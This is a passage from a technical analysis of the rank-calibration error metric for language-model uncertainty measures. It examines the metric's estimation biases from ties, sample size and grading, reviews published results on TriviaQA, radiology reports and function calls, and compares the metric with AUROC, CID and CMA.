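Individual estimates vary around this average. The sum of the distances over all bins is Spearman's footrule, and its variance for a random order is $(B+1)(2B^2+7)/45$. For 20 bins, the standard deviation of the sum is 19.4 places. The empirical RCE is the sum divided by $20\times19=380$, so its standard deviation is about 0.05. A useless score could easily produce an estimate of 0.30, but rarely one below 0.25.

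If the order is completely reversed, the first bin is 19 places from where it should be, the second 17, and so on. The distances add up to $B^2/2$ for an even number of bins, so the empirical RCE is

$$\frac{B}{2(B-1)},$$

or about 0.53 for 20 bins. No other order can give a higher value when all bin averages differ, but some can match it. If the ten most certain bins simply changed places with the ten least certain, each bin would be ten places out and the result would again be 0.53, even though the order within each half was perfect.

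A useless continuous score has a true RCE of 1/2, so 0.35 is a serious underestimate, and more data won't correct it. The true correctness curve is flat, but the bin averages in a sample almost always differ at least slightly, so the estimator ranks the bins at random and some land close to the right rank by chance.

### Tied scores

The estimator makes the opposite mistake when the score has ties. A constant score has a true RCE of 0. If its answers are sorted into 20 equal bins, with ties split arbitrarily, all the bins have the same average uncertainty. For every bin, the share of other bins with uncertainty no higher is therefore 1. Chance differences in correctness still put the bins in some order, so the share of other bins with correctness at least as high takes the values 0, 1/19, 2/19 and so on up to 1. The estimated RCE is the average gap between the two shares, which is exactly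 1/2.

Breaking the ties with a little random noise instead gives an average of 0.35, and putting all tied answers into a single group gives 0. Huang and colleagues say that the bins contain equal numbers of answers and that their boundaries are quantiles of the score, but these two rules conflict when many answers are tied. Following the quantiles puts all the answers with a constant score into one bin and leaves the rest empty. The paper's convention sets the averages of empty bins to 0. For a non-negative uncertainty score, every empty bin then has lower or equal uncertainty and lower correctness than the occupied bin, so the empirical RCE is 1. The same uninformative score can therefore get 0, 0.35, 0.5 or 1, depending on how ties are handled.

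Partial ties cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a score has a few distinct values in the correct order, with a share $p_k$ of the answers at value $k$, and each value fills a whole number of bins. With equal bins, arbitrary splitting and enough data to order the values correctly, the empirical RCE is

$$\frac{B\sum_k p_k^2-1}{2(B-1)}$$

even though the true RCE is 0. For four equally common levels and 20 bins this is 4/38, or 0.105. The table compares the true and estimated values for several scores, again with 20 bins and abundant data.

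| Score | RCE | Empirical RCE |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, correct order | 0 | 0 |
| Four levels: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Four levels: 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| Continuous, useless | 0.5 | 0.35 on average |
| Constant | 0 | 0.5 |
| Continuous, fully inverted | 0.5 | 0.526 |

Scores with few distinct values tend to have a lower true RCE but a higher estimated one. This matters most for verbalized confidence, because models tend to repeat a few round percentages. If a model says "100%" for 60% of its answers, "90%" for 20% and "80%" for the remaining 20%, and its answers really do get worse in that order, the formula still gives an empirical RCE of 0.205. Huang and colleagues report 0.181 for the verbalized confidence of GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, graded by Rouge-L, so ties alone could account for a value of that size. Measuring their contribution would require the share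 of answers at each percentage.

The case for ties is stronger on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Verbalized confidence gets 0.487 there, well above the 0.35 expected from a random order. The likelier explanation seems to be that the model gave nearly all its answers the same percentage, which would produce a score close to 0.5. The model could instead have been more confident in its worse answers, but that would be odd, since the same model and prompt did much better on TriviaQA.

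Some of the graph measures probably have ties too. Huang and colleagues list 49 TriviaQA questions with the percentile of each answer's uncertainty. About half the answers share a degree percentile of 0.761, and nearly all share an eccentricity percentile of 0.999. Percentiles that match to three decimal places are hard to explain unless many answers have identical scores, as would happen if the samples for many questions all agreed.

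The simplest remedy is to keep tied answers together and weight each group by its size. For the four-level measure, this reproduces the calculation in the definition and gives 0.125.

### How much data it takes

Even without ties, noise in the bin averages raises the estimate for a good measure, because if the true order is perfect, noise can only disturb it. Suppose two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.67. The observed accuracies come out in the wrong order about 14% of the time with 566 answers in each bin, and about 31% of the time with 113, the number available from a fifth of TriviaQA. One swap of neighbours adds 2/380, or 0.005, to an otherwise perfect result.

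Huang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by recomputing the empirical RCE for GPT-3.5 on 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of TriviaQA, always with 20 bins. These are the results with Rouge-L as the correctness score:

| Measure | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Degree | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
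| Eigenvalue | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Eccentricity | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.181 |

They conclude that the results are "fairly stable" for moderately large datasets. The order of the measures hardly changes, but the values seem less stable. All six are higher with less data, and the two best measures are affected most. With a fifth of the data, the error of NLL is 60% higher than with all of it. Multiplying these errors by 19 converts them to places, so the average bin is 1.2 places out with the smaller sample and 0.7 with the larger one.

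Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the degree measure improves more between 80% and 100% of the data than between 20% and 80%. This is not what one would expect from averages that gradually become more precise. The values also show no sign of having levelled off at 100%, so the true errors may be lower still.

This makes it risky to compare datasets of different sizes. Huang and colleagues use 3,600 questions from Natural Questions but only 1,000 papers from Meadow, where the model writes titles for abstracts about COVID-19. Meadow therefore has 50 answers per bin, fewer than half as many as the smallest TriviaQA sample. A higher RCE on Meadow could be partly due to its smaller size. Cutting the larger datasets to 1,000 answers would make the comparison fairer.

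Each reported value is an average over 20 bootstrap samples. Each sample consists of $n$ answers drawn at random with replacement from the $n$ in the dataset, so some answers appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The spread of the 20 results indicates how much the estimate depends on the particular answers in the dataset. For NLL, the spread is 0.010 with 20% of the data and 0.007 with all of it, both smaller than the drop of 0.023.

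The spread across resamples doesn't measure bias, though, because all the resamples come from the same answers. Resampling can even add to the bias, because it adds noise to bin averages that are already noisy. For a well-ordered measure, the bootstrap average will therefore tend to exceed the value computed from the original data.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the error is stable across correctness scores, citing values of 0.065, 0.054, 0.037 and 0.039 for NLL on TriviaQA with four different scores. Their full results table lists these figures under SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. The TriviaQA values are 0.038 or 0.039 for three of the scores but 0.146 for METEOR, nearly four times as high.

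The rank-calibration paper acknowledges that the empirical RCE "has not been subjected to a thorough statistical analysis". Later relevant statistical work concerns ECE. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats the version that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and cites the rank-calibration paper only as related work. Chatterjee and Barber prove that their rankECE statistic stays close to its expected value for any model. For a dataset the size of TriviaQA, their bound puts it within 0.029 of that value with 95% probability. They also restate a known negative result, that no single estimator of the squared ECE can be accurate for every distribution, however large the sample.

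The same holds for RCE. Suppose the probability of a right answer falls steadily from 0.501 to 0.499 as a continuous uncertainty score rises. The RCE is then 0, but it is 1/2 if the probability instead rises from 0.499 to 0.501. Telling these two cases apart would take millions of graded answers, and a smaller slope would require even more. So for any sample size, there are two scores that produce practically the same data but have RCEs 1/2 apart, and any estimator must be wrong by about 1/4 on average for at least one of them. A guarantee for the empirical RCE would therefore have to assume that the correctness curve is steep enough for its direction to be detectable from the sample.

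### Critical difference diagrams

Small differences in empirical RCE between measures may be due to chance, and their order sometimes changes with the settings. To compare measures across many runs, Huang and colleagues use critical difference diagrams, a method from Demšar's 2006 work on comparing classifiers over multiple datasets.

In each run, the measures are ranked by RCE, with the lowest at rank 1. The diagram places each measure on a line at its average rank. A Friedman test checks whether the measures differ at all, and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests compare them in pairs. A thick bar joins measures whose differences are not statistically significant. For the chat version of Llama-2 on TriviaQA, NLL has an average rank of 1.04, so it came first in nearly every run. A bar joins the degree and eigenvalue measures.

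The runs include bootstrap samples of the same dataset, which are not independent evidence as separate datasets would be. Drawing more of them makes smaller differences significant without adding new questions. The tests also can't detect systematic error. If ties raise the empirical RCE of verbalized confidence in every run, its poor rank will look highly significant even if its percentages order the answers correctly.

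## Evidence that higher uncertainty often does not mean worse answers

Huang and colleagues estimated the RCE of six uncertainty measures on answers from GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama-2. These models are several generations old, so the numbers don't describe current models. The results are still useful evidence about the measures, because the same measure can be almost perfectly rank-calibrated for one model and worse than a random order for another.

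### Results for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2

Llama-2-7b is a base model, which Meta trained only to continue text, and Llama-2-7b-chat is the same model further trained to follow instructions. Both answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, which has 10,570 questions. GPT-3.5 answered these too and wrote titles for the Meadow abstracts. Huang and colleagues drew the Llama answers at temperature 0.6 and the GPT-3.5 answers at 1.0, with extra runs at other temperatures. They graded every answer with four text-similarity scores: Rouge-L, Rouge-1 (which counts shared words in any order), METEOR and embedding similarity. No human checked the grades because the budget was too small.

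The table shows a selection of the results. For comparison, a useless continuous score gets about 0.35 on average.

| Model | Dataset | Grade | NLL | Semantic entropy | Degree | Eigenvalue | Eccentricity | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | Rouge-L | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | METEOR | 0.146 | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.156 | 0.194 |
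| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | Rouge-L | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.487 |
| GPT-3.5 | SQuAD | Rouge-L | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 | Meadow | Rouge-L | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.278 | 0.289 |
| Llama-2 base | TriviaQA | Rouge-L | 0.206 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.305 | – |
| Llama-2 base | Natural Questions | Rouge-L | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.297 | – |
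| Llama-2 base | SQuAD | Rouge-L | 0.187 | 0.332 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.359 | – |
| Llama-2 base | SQuAD | METEOR | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.299 | – |
| Llama-2 chat | TriviaQA | Rouge-L | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.141 | – |
| Llama-2 chat | Natural Questions | Rouge-L | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.198 | – |
| Llama-2 chat | SQuAD | Rouge-L | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.239 | – |

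NLL has a low rank-calibration error for GPT-3.5, between 0.034 and 0.056 under Rouge-L. For base Llama-2, the error ranges from 0.147 to 0.206. On TriviaQA, the average bin is about four places out of position for the base model and only half a place out for the chat version. But the chat version's error is 0.167 on Natural Questions, so NLL does not work well for instruction-trained models on every dataset.

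The degree and eigenvalue measures show nearly the opposite pattern to NLL. They are excellent for base Llama-2 on TriviaQA, where NLL is poor, and bad for GPT-3.5 on SQuAD, where NLL is excellent. Eccentricity is mediocre or worse everywhere. Its rank-calibration error for base Llama-2 stays around 0.3 or above, which a useless score could easily produce.

The worst results for NLL and semantic entropy, 0.419 and 0.407, come from base Llama-2 on SQuAD with answers graded by METEOR. Both exceed the average for a random order, so answers with higher uncertainty probably got better grades over at least part of the range. Yet grading the same answers by embedding similarity, with the same uncertainties, gives 0.072 for NLL and 0.181 for semantic entropy.

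No measure is best everywhere. The full table has 60 combinations of model, dataset, grade and temperature. NLL has the lowest error in 37 of them, and either degree or eigenvalue in the other 23. Semantic entropy, eccentricity and verbalized confidence never come first. The pattern follows the model and dataset closely: the graph measures win all 12 combinations for base Llama-2 and all eight for the chat version on Natural Questions, while NLL wins 22 of the 24 for GPT-3.5. (The 60 results are far from independent, because Rouge-L and Rouge-1 give almost identical values throughout.)

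### How robust the ranking is

Huang and colleagues claim that the ranking of the measures is robust to the choice of correctness score. But the NLL values they cite for TriviaQA are the SQuAD values, and the actual TriviaQA values differ much more between grades.

The ranking of the measures also changes with the correctness metric. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, semantic entropy is the second-best of the six measures with Rouge-L but the worst with METEOR. Its rank-calibration error rises from 0.059 to 0.209, far outside the bootstrap spread of about 0.01. NLL falls from first to third, behind degree and eigenvalue, although that gap is small enough to be noise.

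They also describe the RCE as stable across temperatures, citing NLL for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. In that experiment, which again uses Rouge-L, the RCE is stable for NLL but not for the other measures.

| Measure | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.104 |
| Degree | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.059 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.207 | 0.129 | 0.079 |
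| Eccentricity | 0.214 | 0.151 | 0.138 |

As the temperature rises, the error of the degree measure falls by more than two thirds, while that of semantic entropy doubles. At a temperature of 0.5, semantic entropy has a much lower error than degree, but at 1.5 its error is higher.

Ties could explain the improvement in the degree measure. At a low temperature, the samples for many questions all agree, so those questions share a single degree score. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the answers have the same score and the measure orders everything else perfectly. With 20 bins, the formula for tied scores then gives an empirical RCE of $p(20p-1)/38$. Ties alone would produce the three observed values for degree if $p$ were about 66%, 51% and 36%. The middle figure is close to the share in the previous section's list of 49 TriviaQA answers, where about half have the same degree percentile. The list may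 not be a random sample, but the match suggests that the degree measure may order its answers much better than 0.126 implies.

The same calculation gives 74% for GPT-3.5 on SQuAD. This is plausible because SQuAD supplies the passage containing the answer, so repeated samples should often agree.

The high RCE values reported in 2024 for the graph measures and for verbalized confidence may come partly or mostly from ties. NLL is practically continuous, so ties can't explain its 0.206 for base Llama-2 on TriviaQA or its 0.419 on SQuAD. Those two values are therefore better evidence that higher uncertainty can fail to mean worse answers, although the RCE doesn't measure how large the reversals are.

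### Newer tasks and models

Machine-written X-ray reports have also produced very low values. Wang and colleagues tested RaDialog, a model that writes a radiology report from a chest X-ray. They sampled ten further reports for each image and measured how much these disagreed with the original, using GREEN, an automatic grader that matches clinical findings and counts errors. Their uncertainty measure is the average disagreement:

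$$U(x)=\frac1{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\bigl(1-\text{GREEN}(\text{original},\ \text{sample}_t)\bigr).$$

When GREEN also graded the original report against the radiologist's own, this measure had an empirical RCE of 0.015, about what three swaps of neighbouring bins would cause. Ordinary entropy, length-normalised entropy and a measure of word overlap between samples each had an RCE of 0.045.

The comparison favours the new measure because GREEN supplies both the uncertainty and the grade, so any quirk of GREEN that makes two reports look alike could affect both in the same way. With RadCliQ, a different clinical grade, the new measure still scored best at 0.02, followed by word overlap at 0.04 and ordinary entropy at 0.09. Length-normalised entropy scored 0.145, so normalising made the ordering worse. With a second report-writing model, the new measure scored 0.02 and 0.025 under the two grades,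 while word overlap scored 0.03 under both.

An uncertainty measure can have a low overall error and still be almost unrelated to answer quality in some group of cases. Over all images, the new measure's correlation with the GREEN grade was −0.53, but it was only −0.08 among images that showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the condition, which appears in about 1% of the positive cases in the training data.

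For function calls, the evidence is a curve rather than an RCE. In function-calling, a language model receives a request and a list of available functions, and writes a call for other software to execute. A wrong call can transfer money or delete data, so users need to know how far to trust a call before it runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) tested eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It counted a call as correct if it had the same functions and arguments as the reference call, with the arguments in any order.

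One of the scores was P(True). The model received ten sampled calls, presented as "brainstormed ideas", followed by the call under test, and had to judge whether that call was true or false. On the reliability diagram, accuracy rises to about 0.75 near a confidence of 0.2, falls to about 0.63 near 0.5, climbs to about 0.90 near 0.8 and then declines again, so higher confidence does not consistently mean better calls. A user who executed calls with a confidence near 0.5 and rejected those near 0.2 would keep the less accurate group.

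The curve is smoothed and combines about 7,700 calls from the eight models, so chance variation in a few calls is unlikely to account for the dip. P(True) was still somewhat useful, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on the same requests. The study's other probability scores behaved better. The curves for NLL and the probability of the least likely token were close to monotone, and the curve for the average token probability was monotone but nearly flat over most of its range.

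Stated confidence has also been a poor guide to accuracy in recent models. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics questions from up to 20 open-weight models, including reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. After each answer, the model stated the probability that the answer was correct. In instruction-trained models, these probabilities did not correlate with accuracy, though OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did slightly better on difficult questions.

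Müller and colleagues don't report RCE, and a high ECE alone wouldn't show whether answers improve as stated confidence rises. The absence of any correlation is more informative, because a steady improvement would have produced one.

Müller and colleagues did find one score that was well calibrated even for answers with many dependent steps, namely the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer. However, good but imperfect calibration doesn't guarantee a low RCE.

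### Answer length

Longer answers tend to have a higher NLL, and some grades also rise with length. Under the definition of Rouge-L that Huang and colleagues use, extra words never lower an answer's grade. In the example about the plague in Athens, the answer "poor hygiene" scored 0.4. "Close quarters and poor hygiene in the crowded city" would score 1, but its extra tokens will usually give it a higher NLL. If enough answers differ in this way, the average grade rises with uncertainty.

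This could account for some of the poor results for base Llama-2, but the 2024 study doesn't test it. Huang and colleagues define a length-normalised NLL but don't report its RCE. A simple test would be to compare the RCE of NLL with and without length normalisation on the same answers.

Santilli and colleagues had warned that length can distort evaluations of uncertainty measures, so Ye and colleagues checked this directly for function calls by using the number of tokens as an uncertainty score. This score's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.64 on different sets of requests, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for NLL, so length alone carried little information about correctness. Dividing NLL by length lowered its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71 when requests of all four answerable types were mixed.

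Long answers also contain tokens that involve no decision. In a function call, an equals sign or the rest of a function's name is often the only possible continuation. Ye and colleagues recomputed NLL using only the tokens that determine choices such as the function, an argument or its value. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on the mixed requests, but a significance test across models found no systematic gain. For this task, neither length nor filler tokens seem to distort the uncertainty ranking much. Function calls have a rigid format, however, so the result may not carry over to free text, where the same answer can be two words or two sentences long.

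### Consistent errors

If a model gives the same false answer every time, any measure based on agreement between samples will rate it as certain. Such errors can reverse two levels of the four-level measure. Suppose each level contains 100 answers, so that level 2 has 50 right and 50 wrong, and the model repeats 30 of the wrong ones in every sample. If a better measure moved these 30 to level 4, level 2 would have 50 right answers out of 70, or 0.71, just above the 0.70 of level 3. Level 4 would drop to 30 out of 130, or 0.23, and the four averages would be in the right order.

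The degree measure assigned the same uncertainty percentile to three GPT-3.5 answers, only one of which was correct. The correct answer was "Roberta Flack", given to a question about a singer. Asked for the only two musical notes that have no flats, GPT-3.5 answered "B and F", but the TriviaQA reference is "C and F". Asked for the title of a collection of Aubrey Beardsley's work, it incorrectly answered "The Yellow Book". NLL placed "Roberta Flack" at the 5th percentile of uncertainty and the two wrong answers at the 69th and 78th.

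In function-calling, such errors seem to result from the format. The average token has a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to Natural Questions, and ten samples fall into an average of 3.4 groups with different meanings instead of 6.4. In one example from Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a mostly correct set of calls but wrongly added the argument year=1882. Every sample repeated the mistake, so semantic entropy detected no disagreement, but NLL could still reflect the slightly lower probability of the token "year".

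Ye and colleagues made the samples more varied by raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, which increased the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.04. Raising the temperature further undid some or all of the gain. The effect is modest, but it supports the idea that excessive agreement between samples was hurting the measure.

The radiology study found a similar pattern in single sentences. In 82.9% of RaDialog reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes confidently invents findings and that their method has trouble detecting this. The errors are therefore concentrated at the low end of the uncertainty scale, where they harm rank-calibration most.

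These cases show that consistent errors happen, but not how much of any RCE comes from them. Answer agreement performed well in Müller and colleagues, so these errors are not always common enough to reverse the averages.

Uncertainty measures can also rank a correct answer as highly uncertain because they treat equivalent samples as different. GPT-3.5 correctly named "Pinza" as Sir Gordon Richards's only Derby winner, yet the answer's semantic entropy was at the 99th percentile. Ye and colleagues compared ways of grouping the same code samples, using Qwen2.5-7B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 with the usual entailment model and 0.75 when only identical strings were grouped together. An entailment model trained on ordinary sentences is evidently poor at detecting whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

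### Rounded and collapsed confidence

Müller and colleagues found that models across their benchmark mostly stated one of the same few percentages, usually a high one. This repetition creates ties, which can inflate the empirical RCE (see the previous section).

Rounding can't reverse the true order, though. Suppose accuracy rose strictly with a model's precise internal confidence, and the model rounded that confidence to the nearest 10%. Every answer rounded to 90% would have a higher precise confidence, and so a higher expected accuracy, than every answer rounded to 80%. Average accuracy would therefore be higher at 90% than at 80%, so the rounded score would still be rank-calibrated even though rounding loses information.

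A real reversal requires the model to use the same percentage for very different kinds of answer. Suppose it gives "95%" both when it has learned the answer and, as a stock phrase, when it hasn't. If these cases are equally common and the answers are right 95% and 35% of the time respectively, answers at 95% are right 65% of the time overall. Answers at 80%, which the model gives only when it has a reasonable guess, could easily be right 75% of the time. This would fit the missing correlation in Müller and colleagues' results, but it is a conjecture. We would need the accuracy at each stated percentage to separate it from the effect of ties.

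Token probabilities can collapse in a similar way. In another experiment, Müller and colleagues asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and used the probability of that letter as the confidence. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not they were right. Mistral's were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread the probability more widely. Müller and colleagues suspect the training methods, because the differences correlate more closely with the company that made the model than with its size or design, but they couldn't test this without access to the training details.

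When most confidences lie between, say, 0.998 and 1, the RCE still ranks them, even though differences that small may have little to do with accuracy. Instruction training does not always make the ranking worse. For Llama-2 on TriviaQA, the RCE of NLL was much lower after instruction training.

### Flawed grading

Some reversals may be due to inaccurate grades. In the list of TriviaQA answers from GPT-3.5, one question, based on a joke from a television comedy, asks which Welsh village has only one gay resident. The model correctly answered "Llanddewi Brefi", but the reference answer misspells both words, so the answers have no words in common and Rouge-L is 0. For another question, the wrong answer "Victoria Beckham (Posh Spice)" scores 0.25 against the reference "Emma Bunton (Baby Spice)" because both contain "Spice".

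Errors like these don't necessarily affect the order. Suppose the true grades are right or wrong, and the grader rejects a share $a$ of the right answers and accepts a share $b$ of the wrong ones, regardless of their uncertainty. The average grade at uncertainty $u$ is then

$$b+(1-a-b)\,\text{reg}(u).$$

As long as $a+b$ is less than 1, the measured curve falls whenever the true curve falls. The measured curve is flatter, so noise in a finite sample will affect the RCE estimate more, but the true RCE doesn't change. Grading errors cause reversals only if they are more common at some levels of uncertainty than at others.

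METEOR has a feature that could do this. Its standard formula multiplies the word-match score by

$$1-0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3,$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words and $c$ is the number of unbroken runs that they form. The factor penalises answers that have the right words in a scattered order. For a perfect one-word answer, however, $c=m=1$ and the grade is only 0.5. A perfect two-word answer gets 0.94 and a perfect three-word answer 0.98.

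One-word answers tend to have a low NLL because they are short, and METEOR penalizes them even when they are correct. If most low-NLL answers are correct, this penalty will make the average score among them rise with NLL. The GPT-3.5 results on TriviaQA fit this explanation. Switching from Rouge-L to METEOR almost quadruples the RCE of NLL and semantic entropy, but raises that of the degree measure, which ignores token probabilities, only from 0.126 to 0.131. On Natural Questions, however, the same switch raises the RCE of NLL only from 0.034 to 0.046, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

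Of the four causes, grading has the clearest experimental support. Huang and colleagues graded the same answers in different ways and kept the uncertainties fixed, so only the grading could have changed the result. For base Llama-2 on SQuAD, NLL's rank-calibration error ranged from 0.072 to 0.419 depending on the grade used. Without human grades, we can't know which of these values is closest to the truth.

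Grading is a less likely explanation for the P(True) curve, because Ye and colleagues compared the structure of function calls, which leaves little room for differences in wording. Pooling could also explain the curve, which combines results from eight models of very different sizes. Suppose a strong model mostly gives confidences near 0.2 and is right 75% of the time, while a weaker one mostly gives confidences near 0.5 and is right 63% of the time. The pooled curve would fall between 0.2 and 0.5 even if accuracy rose with confidence within each model. Only a separate curve for each model could show whether P(True) misorders that model's calls.

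## Rank-calibration compared with AUROC, rank correlation and abstention curves

RCE doesn't require a cut-off between right and wrong answers, unlike AUROC, the usual statistic for comparing uncertainty measures. However, RCE depends only on the order of the average grades along the correctness curve, so a measure that barely separates good answers from bad ones can have a perfect RCE of 0.

### How the cut-off affects AUROC

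For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, Huang and colleagues computed AUROC at a range of Rouge-L cut-offs. NLL looked worse than the other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8, although the answers and their uncertainties stayed the same. The choice of cut-off matters even more for the Meadow titles, because fewer of their grades lie near 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off relabels more answers.

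The cut-off for counting an answer as right can change which measure has the higher AUROC. Suppose a third of the answers have a grade of 0, a third have 0.5 and a third have 1. Measure A gives high uncertainty only to the answers with grade 0, and measure B gives low uncertainty only to the answers with grade 1. With a cut-off of 0.3, A has an AUROC of 1 because it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. B has 0.75 because it gives half of the right answers the same high uncertainty as the wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.8, A has 0.75 and B has 1. The order changes because AUROC measures how well uncertainty detects complete failures when the cut-off is low, and perfect answers when it is high.

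RCE doesn't show which of the two is better either. The average grade falls from 0.75 to 0 for A and from 1 to 0.25 for B, so both have an RCE of 0.

### Order without steepness

The four-level measure has average correctness 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 and an RCE of 0.125. If each level contains ten answers, graded right or wrong, there are 24 right and 16 wrong answers, which make 384 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has lower uncertainty in 234 pairs and the two tie in 76. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (234 + 38)/384, or 0.708.

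A measure whose averages are 0.603, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.597 has an RCE of 0 because they fall in the correct order, but its AUROC is only 0.503. Anyone choosing by RCE alone would prefer this almost useless measure to the original one.

AUROC differs here because it depends on how far the curve falls. Let $R$ be the share of answers with higher uncertainty than a given answer, plus half the share that tie with it, and let $\pi$ be the fraction of right answers. The definitions in Walz and colleagues imply that

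$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,R)}{\pi(1-\pi)} .$$

For the original measure, the covariance is 0.05 and $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.24, which again gives an AUROC of 0.708. If every average on the curve moves 100 times closer to the overall mean, the covariance and the distance between AUROC and 1/2 both shrink by a factor of 100.

Resolution measures the spread of the curve directly. It is the variance of expected correctness over the answers, $\operatorname{Var}(\text{reg}(U))$.

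| Average correctness at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | RCE | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.708 | 0.05 |
| 0.603, 0.601, 0.599, 0.597 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.000005 |

Resolution measures how much expected correctness varies across uncertainty levels, which RCE does not capture, but it does not depend on the order of those levels. Swapping two levels leaves resolution unchanged, and so does inverting the whole measure. Reporting it with RCE therefore gives more information than reporting either alone.

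With limited data, the empirical RCE depends somewhat on how steep the curve is, because noise scrambles the order of the bin averages when the curve is nearly flat. A nearly useless continuous score therefore gets a high empirical RCE in a small sample, but this estimate approaches 0 as the sample grows.

### Dependence on the model's accuracy

Huang and colleagues also want a statistic that judges the uncertainty measure separately from the model. Their main example of one that fails to do this is AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of them, starting with the most uncertain. If every answer has a grade between 0.9 and 1, AUARC is at least 0.9 for any measure, however poor. The four-level measure has an AUARC of only 0.76 because the model behind it is right 60% of the time.

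They say that RCE, like ECE, is "not directly tied" to the quality of the model's answers. This is partly true. Suppose a model gives more right answers, while the distribution of uncertainty among right answers and among wrong answers stays the same. The odds of a right answer then rise by the same factor at every level of uncertainty, so the levels keep their ranking by accuracy, and a rank-calibrated measure stays rank-calibrated. An RCE above 0 can shift somewhat, because the share of answers at each level changes. AUROC stays the same under these conditions, so RCE has no advantage over it on this point.

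The claim fails when a model answers every question correctly or every question wrongly. The correctness curve is then flat, so any continuous measure has an RCE of 1/2, the same as a useless score. But no score could be informative in these cases, because all the answers are equally good. AUROC is undefined, since there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

In finite samples, the empirical RCE can also be misleadingly high for very accurate models. Suppose accuracy falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.4 across 20 bins of 566 answers each, the bin size for TriviaQA. Two neighbouring bins near the middle will appear in the wrong order by chance about 23% of the time. If accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.97 instead, this happens about 45% of the time, almost as often as with a useless score. The more accurate model will therefore have a higher empirical RCE, even though the true RCE is 0 in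 both cases.

### CID and CMA

Walz and colleagues study two statistics that extend AUROC to continuous grades. The C index (CID), which comes from medical statistics, is the probability that the better of two random answers with different grades has lower uncertainty, with ties in uncertainty counting half. The coefficient of monotone association (CMA), the rank correlation coefficient mentioned earlier, uses the same pairs but gives more weight to those whose grades are further apart in rank.

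CMA and CID both equal AUROC when grades are right-or-wrong, and both are 1/2 when the score is unrelated to the grade. When scores and grades are continuous, CMA is $(\rho+1)/2$ and CID is $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\rho$ and $\tau$ are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations between certainty and grade.

CMA also removes the choice of cut-off in a transparent way, by averaging over all possible cut-offs. Write $\text{AUROC}_\alpha$ for the AUROC when the cut-off labels the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the answers as wrong. For continuous grades,

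$$\text{CMA}=6\int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\text{AUROC}_\alpha\,d\alpha .$$

The weight $6\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is greatest when the cut-off splits the answers in half, and it falls to zero at the extremes. In the example with grades 0, 0.5 and 1, the two possible cut-offs have equal weight, so measures A and B both have a CMA of 0.875, the average of 1 and 0.75. Their CID is 0.833.

Walz and colleagues slightly prefer CMA because it depends less on how finely the grader divides the scale. For both statistics, they derive confidence intervals and a test of whether two uncertainty measures differ on the same answers. In simulations, the CMA test had almost exactly the intended false-alarm rate, even with 50 observations.

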